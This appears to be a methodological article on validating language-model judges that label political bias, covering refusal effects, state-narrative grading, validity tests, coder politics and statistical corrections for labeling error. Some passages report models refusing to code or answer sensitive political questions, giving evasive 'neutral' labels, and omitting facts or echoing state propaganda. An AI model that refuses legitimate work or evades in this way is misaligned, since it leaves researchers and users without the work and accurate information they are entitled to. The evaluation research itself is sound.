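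The prompt defined neutrality in detail, following Wikipedia's own policy. To check that this didn't favour Wikipedia, the researchers removed the definition and had the judges rate 100 pairs of articles again. About 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same, which suggests the definition gave Wikipedia little advantage. However, the judges may have relied on their own idea of neutrality even when they had the definition, which could also explain why their standards differed so much under the same definition.

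The articles name the politicians, so the judges could know each one's party even if the party labels were masked. The paired design offers some protection. If a judge rates every article about a politician one point too favourably, the error affects both encyclopedias and cancels out of the difference. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia was relatively more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia was relatively more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality. These comparisons are less vulnerable to this kind of bias than the results for either encyclopedia alone.

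### Slant without a named source

A strict judge is politically slanted only if it is stricter with one side's texts. This can happen when the judge relies on a cue that usually goes with an ideology. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels of political news articles and found that models without task-specific training overstated how much an article's tone towards a topic reveals about its ideology. On strongly partisan topics, the models still agreed with people about the direction. Relying on tone is more likely to cause errors when an article is balanced or its topic has become less partisan since the model was trained.

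A model's accuracy on one political dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested seven models on three datasets of political statements. Accuracy differed more between datasets than between models or prompts, and was lower when the target of a statement was ambiguous.

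Some researchers choose a judge by where its developer is based. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) used an American model to label the ideology of US election posts, because earlier work had found that models' outputs vary with the political culture of their developers. The reasoning is sensible, but the model was the small Llama 3.2 3B, which did badly on ContentBench's sarcastic posts. A more capable foreign model might well have labeled the election posts more accurately.

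### Judges that refuse to code

A judge may also decline to label a text because the subject is sensitive. Most figures on political refusals measure how often models refuse to answer questions, rather than how often they refuse to code texts. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a 2026 study of 145 politically sensitive questions, in which Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent and Western models 0 to 3 percent. Refusal rates for coding may differ, since a model that won't discuss a massacre may still classify a paragraph about it. The figures are still a reason to check for missing labels, especially when the judge is a Chinese model.

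Even a few refusals can distort a result, because they are unlikely to be random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are extremist and a judge refuses to code 60 posts, 50 of them extremist. If the researcher drops the refusals, the measured share of extremist posts falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. Krippendorff's alpha would not reveal this, because the researcher would calculate it only from the posts the judge coded.

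A judge may return a safe label instead of refusing, which is harder to notice than an outright refusal. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's many "neutral" ratings may be related to its general reluctance to discuss political subjects. They did not test this, and DeepSeek may just be lenient. An evaluator could test this by giving the judge equally slanted articles on sensitive and harmless subjects. If it rates only the sensitive ones neutral, leniency does not explain the ratings. Outright refusals should have a separate code, and people should label those texts.

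### Grading answers for state narratives

Governments have begun to grade models for political content too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives models a "CCP alignment score", which is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a set of questions. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

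CAISI had earlier tested models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, and NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as American models did. DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with 5 percent of the talking points in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. When rates are this low, small grading errors can greatly change the ratio between them. If a grader wrongly finds a talking point 2 percent of the time, those errors could account for most of the American models' score, and the true ratio would be much higher than four.

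CAISI expanded its questions and list of narratives before it tested Kimi, and warns that the new scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on state narratives.

Judges can also miss a large share of state-aligned content. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three human experts and two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, labeled the same 200 answers from models that process both images and text. A majority of the experts agreed with 86 percent of Claude's flags for state-aligned framing and 95 percent of GPT-5.5's. But Claude found only 44 percent of the cases the experts identified, and GPT-5.5 only 46 percent. These figures imply that each judge reported about half as much state-aligned framing as the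 experts did.

The researchers therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the experts are right. But the experts agreed with each other much less on state-aligned framing (Gwet's AC1 of 0.39) than on whether an answer was a refusal (0.97). A different panel of experts might not have flagged some of the cases that the judges "missed".

The rubric causes much of the difficulty. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a five-point scale of alignment with the Chinese government on which open discussion scores 1, a refusal scores 3 and obvious propaganda scores 5. A model that refuses half of the questions and answers the rest frankly would average 2, the same as a model that answers everything with mild deflection. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by counting refusals separately and scoring only the remaining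 answers from 1 to 5. A single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned those scores. On a related task with eight categories, it agreed with human labels only 54 to 57 percent of the time, and the researchers advise using the scores only as rough rankings.

A rubric also has to distinguish reporting a government's view from endorsing it. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) audited leading chatbots on Russia's war in Ukraine and found that they repeated Kremlin propaganda much less often than previous work had suggested. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. A grader that counted every mention as propaganda would therefore report at least twice as many cases as one that counted only unchallenged mentions.

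Omissions raise the opposite problem, because a judge that looks for false claims might miss them. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek and warned that it "conceals key information" on Estonian security, Sarah Cook reports for the Center for European Policy Analysis. When the Estonians asked about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, DeepSeek referred only vaguely to international concern and added that China has always supported peace and dialogue, according to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. To catch the omission, the codebook would have to list the facts an adequate answer must include, and people would have to agree on that list.

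Judges can also grade for loyalty to the Chinese state. In *Adversarial Alignment* (2026), a small Qwen model scores answers on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity by how well they adhere to "Chinese values and ideology". Its scores were identical to those of human annotators about 87 percent of the time. An answer about Taiwan that gets full marks from this judge could get the worst possible score from an American one, even if each judge agreed closely with the people who wrote its rubric.

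## Checking validity when the category is disputed

When a Chinese judge and an American judge assign opposite labels to the same answer, agreement figures cannot show which judge, if either, is measuring political bias.

Suppose a codebook tells coders to mark an answer as biased if it gives one side more words than the other. Two coders with a word counter will agree every time, so their labels will be perfectly reliable, with an alpha of 1. But the labels will not be valid, because they do not measure what most people mean by bias. The coders would not mark an answer as biased if it gave each side 100 words but used one side's 100 to ridicule that side.

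### From "political bias" to a score

In *Measurement Validity* (2002), the political scientists Adcock and Collier divide measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, the range of meanings people attach to a word. The researcher chooses one meaning and defines it, which produces the second level, the systematized concept. The third is the indicator, a procedure for scoring cases by that definition, such as a rubric applied by a judge. The fourth is the scores themselves. Researchers also return to earlier levels, for instance when strange scores lead them to improve the definition.

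"Political bias" is a background concept with at least three systematized versions:

| | Equal help | Absence of opinion | Left–right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematized concept | The model helps users on both sides equally well | The model does not take political stances of its own | The model's answers fall near the centre of a left–right scale |
| Indicator | A judge compares answers to paired requests | A judge rates how firmly each answer takes a stance | A judge rates left-wing and right-wing traits |
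| Score | Share of pairs that pass | Average commitment to a stance | Average position |

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if it argues firmly for the left on half of all issues and for the right on the other half, its average position is in the centre even though it takes a side on every issue.

Grok is among the most biased models or among the least, depending on the definition of bias. PoliticsBench, the role-play test by Khetan and Khetan, measured both political position and commitment to a stance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least committed of the eight models, at 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5, but also the furthest from the centre, at 27.6 points to the left. Grok-4.1 was the most committed (4.73) and the second nearest to the centre, at 17.8 points to the right. In another table, Grok is only 7.8 points to the right, nearer the centre than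 any other model, but with a standard deviation of 31, which suggests that strong positions on both sides were cancelling out. The earlier Grok 4 came second of six in Anthropic's test of equal help.

Adcock and Collier separate disputes about measurement from disputes about concepts. Someone who objects to Mexico's score of 5 out of 10 on a democracy scale may think the scale applies its own definition badly, or may reject the definition. Only the first objection is about validity. Similarly, a critic who points out that a judge passed a polite non-answer is questioning how equal help was measured. Testing the judge cannot resolve the objection that a model should not help equally with true and false claims, because that objection is to the concept.

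Researchers still can't choose any definition they like, because people who use a word roughly agree on what it can mean, and a researcher who goes outside that range will be misunderstood. Adcock and Collier advise researchers to justify their choice within that range by the purpose of the study, and not to insist that it is what the word "really" means.

Poli-Bias swaps the countries in invented conflicts, and Abboud and colleagues had to decide whether a model's factual objection to only one version counts as unequal treatment. One model accepted a scenario in which Saudi Arabia drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building. With the roles reversed, it objected that Yemen's forces have no such capability. Abboud and colleagues count this as unequal treatment, though the objection may be accurate, and also report scores without such pairs. Leaving them out lowers Qwen3.5-122B's score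 from 4.96 to 3.27 and moves it from the most uneven of the seven models to the fourth most uneven.

### Content validity

Psychologists once treated these checks as separate kinds of validity, any one of which was enough. Adcock and Collier, following later work, treat them as different kinds of evidence for the same claim, that the scores capture the systematized concept.

Content validation means checking whether the codebook covers everything in the definition and nothing else. PoliticsBench scores ten traits from 0 to 20, counting five as left-wing and five as right-wing. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing, but both describe how someone argues rather than what they want, so people on either side can show either trait.

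Counting nuanced pragmatism as left-wing and moral certainty as right-wing changes how the models rank by distance from the centre. To get a model's position, Khetan and Khetan subtract 10 from each trait score, multiply by a weight and add up the results. Claude is 27.6 points to the left, and 6.8 of those points come from its high score for nuanced pragmatism. Grok is 17.8 points to the right, and 7.9 of those come from its high score for moral certainty. Without these two traits, Claude moves from furthest from the centre to fourth furthest, and Grok becomes the nearest.

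A codebook that covers a concept in one country may not cover it in another. In a five-country study of political participation that Adcock and Collier discuss, party membership meant much the same thing in four of the countries but not in the United States, so the researchers counted work on election campaigns there instead. Similarly, in a left–right rubric, support for public healthcare is a good sign of left-wing views in the United States but a poor one in Britain, where the main conservative party also supports it.

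### Convergent and discriminant validity

Measures of the same concept should agree with one another (convergent validity) and should not simply track something else, such as length or tone (discriminant validity).

If moral certainty were a right-wing trait, models that score high on it should also lean right on the other traits. Grok does, but among the other seven models in PoliticsBench, the correlation between moral certainty and position on the eight remaining traits is about 0.01. The correlation between nuanced pragmatism and a left-wing position is 0.25. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these correlations don't support keeping either trait in the scale.

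A second method is a more convincing check if it doesn't use a judge. In one of the Poli-Bias tasks, models rated the severity of a violation from 1 to 10, so Abboud and colleagues could compare the ratings before and after swapping the countries. For all seven models, the ratings changed more for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional or uncontested ones, which agrees with the judge's scores. But the two methods rank the models differently. Gemma-4-31B had the smallest difference between contested and control countries in the judge's scores and the largest in its own ratings. The judge's scores are therefore better evidence that models treat countries unevenly than of which models do so more.

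Discriminant checks are useful when one judge scores several things at once. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three judges place answers on a left–right scale and flag four kinds of bias: ignoring trade-offs, loaded wording, leaving out one side's arguments, and moral judgments that go beyond the evidence. An answer can favour a left-wing policy without showing any of these biases. If the flags rose and fell exactly with distance from the centre, the judges would probably be recording one overall impression several times.

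### Known groups

A known-groups test uses texts whose correct order is clear beforehand. Khetan and Khetan gave their judges a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one:

| Control answer | Average score (left is positive) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |

The judges easily distinguished the left-leaning answer from the right-leaning one, but they wrongly placed the balanced answer left of centre. They also agreed much more closely on the balanced answer than on the other two.

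Khetan and Khetan conclude that current model judges do not score neutral answers as exactly centred. The rubric may be more responsible for this than the judges are. A balanced answer should score high on nuanced pragmatism and low on moral certainty. If it gets 18 and 4 out of 20 on those traits, the rubric's weights place it 13 points to the left even if the judge scores it as perfectly neutral on the other eight, and replacing the judge would not correct this.

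The results depend heavily on which score counts as neutral. If the balanced control answer is the zero point, Grok is 33 points to the right and every other model is within about 12 points of zero. One control answer is too little evidence for moving the zero point, but it is a good reason not to treat a score of 25 as proof that a model leans left. A better test would have dozens of controls, including mildly slanted ones, because almost any judge can tell opposing manifestos apart.

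### Prediction of outside facts

Valid labels should also predict things that the coder did not see. Suppose a language model codes senators' speeches on a border bill before the vote. Senators whose speeches it labels "opposes" should vote against the bill far more often than senators whose speeches it labels "favours". The votes can also help when a coding rule is disputed, such as whether calling the bill too weak counts as opposing it. If most senators who make that complaint go on to vote for the bill, a codebook that counts it as opposition is probably wrong. The test is imperfect because party pressure also affects how senators vote.

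A model has no voting record to check its slant scores against, so the closest external check is how readers perceive its answers. Khetan and Khetan cite a survey of more than 10,000 Americans by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in which respondents saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of 24 models. The PoliticsBench results point in the same direction, but a scale that places a balanced answer 15 points to the left would rate most models as left-leaning regardless of their actual slant. A more demanding test would check whether readers and judges agree on which models lean furthest.

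### Invariance when irrelevant details change

A score should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Abboud and colleagues tested this with a baseline in which they reworded only the opening line of a prompt, kept the countries the same, and had the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the model's two answers. The average score for uneven treatment should have been near 0, but on contested conflicts it was 2.54, compared with 3.78 when the countries were swapped. About two thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. Only the 1.24 points added by swapping the countries can be evidence of bias.

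The order of the answers also affected Claude's grades. When Claude graded the same pair with the answers reversed, it gave the same total only 44 percent of the time, and the totals differed by 0.83 points on average. Abboud and colleagues therefore graded every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

They then hid the countries from the judge by replacing the names, capitals, leaders and telltale places in 1,050 pairs of answers with "Country X" and "Country Y". When they replaced only the country names, the second judge, GLM-4.7, could still identify both countries in about 45 percent of the active conflicts. After the fuller masking, it could do so in 10 percent.

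Masking the country names lowered Claude's scores for contested pairs by 0.25 points on the 15-point scale, and those for fictional countries by 0.05. Claude's unevenness scores therefore depended very little on knowing which countries were involved. Masking had a larger effect on Claude's judgement of which country the model had favoured. Among pairs where Claude saw a favoured side, the share favouring Israel fell from 78 to 50 percent, and the share favouring the United States from 79 to 54 percent. For Ukraine it fell only from 82 to 72 percent. Abboud and colleagues point out that Claude may have been prejudiced or may have been using relevant knowledge that masking removed, and their design cannot separate the two. A researcher could use these scores to report how unevenly a model treats countries, but should be much more careful about naming the country it favours.

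Researchers often assume invariance without testing it. Fu and colleagues measured how far models' political stances moved when users revealed an opinion or an identity, and assumed that any bias in the judges was about the same in every condition and so would cancel out. The judges agreed closely on the models' initial leanings, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less on the shifts when users revealed both an opinion and an identity, which mattered more to the study, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.76. The assumption could fail if, for example, models answer emotional users more emotionally and a judge mistakes emotion for partisanship.

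As its last check, Poli-Bias compares its judges with two human annotators, both master's students in language technology. The judges agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other, but Claude's combined verdict on the favoured country matched theirs in 96 percent of the cases where both named one. This suggests that the judge can follow the rubric, but two students cannot represent how Israelis and Palestinians, or Russians and Ukrainians, would read the same answers.

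### How labels vary with the coder

Several studies have found that coders' politics affect their labels. *Data Bias Management* (2023) describes an experiment by La Barbera and colleagues in which Republican voters rated statements by Republican politicians as more truthful than other coders did, and Democratic voters did the same for Democratic politicians. In *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), labels for American images and Dutch texts differed significantly with coders' gender and political identity.

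Kathirgamalingam, Lind, Bernhard-Harrer and Boomgaarden compared human and model coders on racism in German news, in a study described in *Transformative Tools, Emerging Challenges* (Choucair, Kathirgamalingam and colleagues, 2024). The 164 crowd workers first answered questions about their politics and their experience of racism. They then studied a definition with examples, and each coded 15 paragraphs from a set of 360 as racist or not. The paragraphs came from mainstream and far-right outlets, and each mentioned a potential target of racism, such as migrants.

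*Agree to Disagree?*, the preprint of the study, reports that coders who were affected by marginalization or aware of it labeled the texts in systematically different ways from other coders. Kathirgamalingam's summary in *Tracing Racism in Text Data* instead emphasizes education and contact with affected people. The evidence that coders' backgrounds matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular trait does.

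In *Paying Attention to Marginalised Groups in Human and Computational Content Coding* (Bruns, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o coded the same paragraphs as human coders, first with no assigned identity and then in the role of 16 different people. The models called more of the texts racist than the human coders did, especially when a text mentioned crime by an outgroup, gave migration figures or contained a slur. GPT-4o was closer to the human coders on average, but still diverged from them on crime and migration. With no assigned identity, the models mostly gave different labels than they did in the role of someone affected by racism. A model with no assigned identity is therefore no substitute for coders affected by racism, and a model playing that role may not be one either.

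Both models are old, and not all models find more racism than people do. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three small open models and found that one, Zephyr, systematically avoided harmful labels.

There is also evidence that coders' politics matter less than the text. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, asked 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States what position a party was taking in statements that were either explicit ("Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult") or vague ("Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders"). Overall, respondents' ideological distance from the party made practically no difference to their accuracy. For vague statements, accuracy differed modestly, by about 5 to 10 percentage points, but the direction varied with the country and with how strictly the researchers defined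 a correct answer.

Vagueness had a much larger effect. Most respondents saw a position, usually a negative one, in vague statements that the researchers had written to contain none. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) similarly found that item difficulty predicted agreement between models and people far better than the people's demographics did. A researcher should therefore fix vague rules before blaming disagreement on politics. But a researcher can only tell whether politics matters in a particular study by asking the coders about theirs. Six people in Germany labeled the anti-immigrant TikTok comments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), and the researchers acknowledge that they did not screen these coders for political orientation.

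### Experts, a balanced panel or separate scores

Someone still has to decide whose labels count as correct, and one option is to use a single expert standard. Experts know the law, the history and the coded language that outsiders miss, and they can explain their decisions. This argument is strong when the category has a technical definition, as genocide does in international law. But expertise can settle only whether a text fits a definition, not which definition to use, and the choice of experts may determine the labels. Van der Velden and colleagues warn that coders can agree closely just because they share an outlook. A panel of scholars who all see opposition to immigration as extremist would produce very reliable labels that many voters would reject.

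A politically balanced panel keeps one side from controlling the labels. Its members' opposing biases may cancel out, as they could for the Republican and Democratic voters who trusted their own politicians more, and the side that loses a dispute is more likely to accept the result. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) shows that recruiting such a panel is practical. It collected two ratings of each social media post from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black participants.

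However, the midpoint between two parties' views is not necessarily fair or true. If one party's voters come to believe that an election was stolen, a balanced panel will treat the question as more open than the evidence supports, and its standard will shift whenever a party's views do. A panel balanced by party can also leave out the people a text is about. Three Democrats and three Republicans coding texts about immigrants may include no immigrants, and weighting the panel to match the population would let the majority outvote them. Evaluators cannot safely replace the missing members by telling a model to play them. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that simple persona prompts often failed to improve labels and sometimes made them worse.

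The third option is to publish separate scores by group. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, formed separate pools of raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ to study how identity affects toxicity labels. With separate scores, a reader can see that, say, 20 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans found an answer biased, which a single figure of 40 percent would not show.

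But a group score can hide disagreement within the group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring what individuals think from their group's average. Someone also has to choose the groups, and small ones give imprecise results. If 20 raters split evenly on an answer, the margin of error is about ±22 percentage points.

For a disputed category, it is best to start by scoring models separately against each party's coders, because an evaluator can average the scores later but cannot recover them from an average. If the models rank in the same order on both scores, a combined score does little harm. Experts are more useful for checking whether coders applied the written definition.

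### A test set for "one-sided answer"

An evaluator could test a judge on one narrow version of political bias, namely whether an answer to a neutral policy question includes each side's main argument. The test below is for the United States, and its cutoffs are conventions that the evaluator should set before seeing any results.

The evaluator chooses 40 policy questions, half about policies that Democrats tend to favour and half about policies that Republicans tend to favour. For each question, the evaluator drafts one main argument for each party's usual position. As a content check, the evaluator shows each argument to ten of that party's supporters and redrafts it if fewer than eight would want a fair answer to include it.

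The codebook has four labels: "omits the Democratic argument", "omits the Republican argument", "includes both" and "gives neither". An argument counts as omitted if it is missing or if the answer dismisses it without giving a reason. Coders ignore length, order, tone and whether they find the argument convincing. The set contains 440 answers:

| Answers | Number | Intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Democratic argument | 40 | Omits the Republican argument |
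| Only the Republican argument | 40 | Omits the Democratic argument |
| Both arguments, with reasons | 40 | Includes both |
| Both, but one dismissed without a reason (20 for each party) | 40 | Omits the dismissed argument |
| Only a remark that the issue is complex | 40 | Gives neither |
| The 40 balanced answers again, each with the order reversed, the length doubled or the tone made more confident | 120 | Includes both |
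| Real answers from three models | 120 | None set in advance |

Two trained coders, ten Democrats and ten Republicans label everything except the 120 altered answers. They work alone and see neither the intended labels nor the judge's. The judge labels all 440 answers, one at a time and in random order, and then labels the 40 original balanced answers three more times. A second judge from another company does the same. The evaluator then makes five checks:

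1. **Reproducibility.** The trained coders need an alpha of at least 0.800. If they fall short, the evaluator revises the codebook and starts again with new coders.
2. **Known groups.** The judge must label at least 38 of the 40 answers correctly in each of the first three rows. The evaluator also counts which side its errors favour. If it mislabels eight balanced answers and says that all eight omit the Republican argument, the odds of so lopsided a result by chance are less than 1 in 100.
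3. **Discriminant validity.** The judge must label at least 38 of the 40 remarks about complexity "gives neither". A judge that labels them "includes both" is mistaking politeness for balance.
4. **Invariance.** The altered answers may produce at most six more changed labels than the 120 repeat labels of the unaltered ones.
5. **Outside facts.** Ten new readers from each party, who have not seen the codebook, read the real answers and say whether each one contains an argument they would make themselves. When the judge's label is "omits the Republican argument", Republicans should say yes at least 20 percentage points less often than Democrats, and the reverse should hold for the opposite label. The evaluator needs at least 20 real answers with each label for this comparison and should collect more if there are too few.

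Finally, the evaluator counts how many of each model's real answers the judge, the trained coders, the Democrats and the Republicans each consider one-sided. If Democrats and Republicans rank the three models differently, the evaluator should publish both rankings, even if the judge passed all five checks.

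## What coding errors do to the conclusions

A judge can pass every validity check and still mislabel some answers. Mislabeling even a few percent of them can nearly double a reported rate or make two models that behave identically appear to differ.

### How a 5 percent refusal rate becomes 9.25 percent

Suppose a model refuses 500 of 10,000 political requests, or 5 percent. A judge catches 90 percent of the refusals and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other answers:

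| | Refusals | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Judge does not flag | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The judge labels almost 95 percent of the answers correctly, but its labels give a refusal rate of 9.25 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. More than half of the answers it flags as refusals are ordinary answers, because ordinary answers outnumber refusals 19 to 1.

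An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo this. Sensitivity is the share of refusals that the judge flags (0.90 here), and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone (0.95). Together they determine the reported rate:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

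true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0425 / 0.85, which is 0.05.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model judges and estimates the two error rates from a set of answers that people have also labeled. The set must be large when the label is rare. If people check 100 ordinary answers and find five false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. The corrected refusal rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 9 percent, even if the evaluator knows the sensitivity exactly. With 1,000 ordinary answers and 50 false alarms, the range for the corrected refusal rate narrows to about 3 to 6 percent.

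Researchers already use the correction on a large scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. The team estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs and used these estimates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The specificity estimate is based on only three false alarms, and the team acknowledges that the method assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

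### A gap between two models that does not exist

That assumption is risky when an evaluator compares models. Suppose a second model also refuses 5 percent of requests, and the judge still catches 90 percent of the refusals. This model adds fewer caveats to its ordinary answers, so the judge wrongly flags only 2 percent of them as refusals. The measured refusal rate is then 6.4 percent for the second model and 9.25 percent for the first. With 1,000 answers from each, the difference would be statistically significant on a standard test, and collecting more answers would only make the false result look more certain.

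Correcting both models with the first model's error rates lowers the second model's rate to about 1.6 percent and widens the false gap from 2.85 points to about 3.4. The gap widens because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, so dividing by it magnifies any mismatch between the models more when the judge is poor.

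Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

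On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Similar error rates in a modest sample are therefore not enough to justify a shared correction when the models score close together. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between models.

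Language models that judge political content are likely to have uneven error rates. A judge that accepts polite non-answers, as GPT-5 sometimes did, will make more mistakes on a model that often gives them. A judge that uses party labels to interpret vague statements will make different mistakes for each party.

### "Large Language Model Hacking"

The same problem affects research that uses a model's labels to test a hypothesis. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study whose labels were 90 percent accurate. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95. Labeling errors bias results this way when they are related to the variables under study, such as a writer's party.

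In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, including stance, ideology and framing, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

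For each hypothesis, the team ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong in three cases:

- The model's labels showed a significant difference and the human labels did not.
- The human labels showed a significant difference and the model's labels did not.
- Both showed a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. It was lowest for GPT-4o, at 31 percent, and about 50 percent for the smallest models, barely better than the 53 percent for random labels. GPT-4o found a difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32 percent of the differences that the human labels did show and reversed the direction of another 4 percent.

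The risk of reaching a wrong conclusion depended heavily on the task. It was as low as 5 percent for detecting humor, but for some models it exceeded 65 percent for classifying ideology, framing and factuality. High accuracy reduced this risk but did not eliminate it. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Baumann and colleagues define a wrong conclusion strictly. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, they count a false positive, even though the two results are nearly the same. False positives reached almost 70 percent for hypotheses close to the 0.05 threshold. But there were also many errors far from the threshold, so borderline cases explain only some of them. The models they tested are well behind current ones, and since larger models did better in the study, the average risk today may be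 lower.

A researcher could nearly always get a false positive by choosing a particular model and prompt. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels. The figure was 69.7 percent with only the seven best models. At least one combination could also hide the difference in 98.1 percent of the cases where there was a real one, and at least one could reverse it in 68.3 percent.

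These figures partly reflect the number of attempts, about 100 combinations per task. A set of 100 independent tests with a 5 percent false-positive rate would almost always produce at least one false positive. The 26 percent for GPT-4o is more worrying, because it applies to honest researchers who try one prompt. The 94.4 percent is a reason to choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and to publish the results of every combination tried.

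Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between the risk and how often human coders agreed. They conclude that high human agreement is not a reason to trust a model's labels without checking them. That advice is sound, but the evidence that risk and agreement are unrelated is weak. The team had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so most of the tasks with a known alpha (a measure of agreement) had a perfect score of 1, which left few tasks with low agreement for comparison.

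### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a judge's results without assuming anything about its errors. For a simple rate, the procedure has four steps:

1. The judge labels every answer.
2. The researcher draws a random sample, and people label it without seeing the judge's labels.
3. The researcher compares the judge's rate in the sample with its rate across all the answers, to see whether the sample is typical.
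4. The researcher adjusts the human rate for any difference.

The formula is:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

where w is the weight given to the judge. Suppose people label 400 of the 10,000 answers in the refusal example and find 26 refusals, or 6.5 percent. The judge flagged 11 percent of the sample but only 9.25 percent of all the answers, so the sample probably contains too many refusals. With a weight of 1, as in the original method, the corrected rate is 6.5 + (9.25 − 11), or 4.75 percent. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that gives the most precise estimate, which is about 0.48 here. The corrected rate is then about 5.7 percent.

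The gain in precision is modest. The 400 human labels alone give a margin of error of about ±2.1 points. A weight of 1 widens it slightly to ±2.2, because the judge produces so many false positives. The better weight narrows it to ±1.7, so the judge's 10,000 labels add about as much precision as 260 extra human labels would. To estimate the refusal rate to within one point, the researcher would need about 1,200 human labels with the judge's help and about 1,800 without it.

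Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, extends the same idea to regressions. The researcher trains a statistical model on the human-labeled texts to predict the human label from the judge's label and other facts about the text. To keep the predictions honest, the researcher splits the texts into groups and never uses a text's own group to predict its label. Each text then gets an adjusted label:

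- If no person labeled the text, the adjusted label is the prediction.
- If a person did, it is the prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being sampled.

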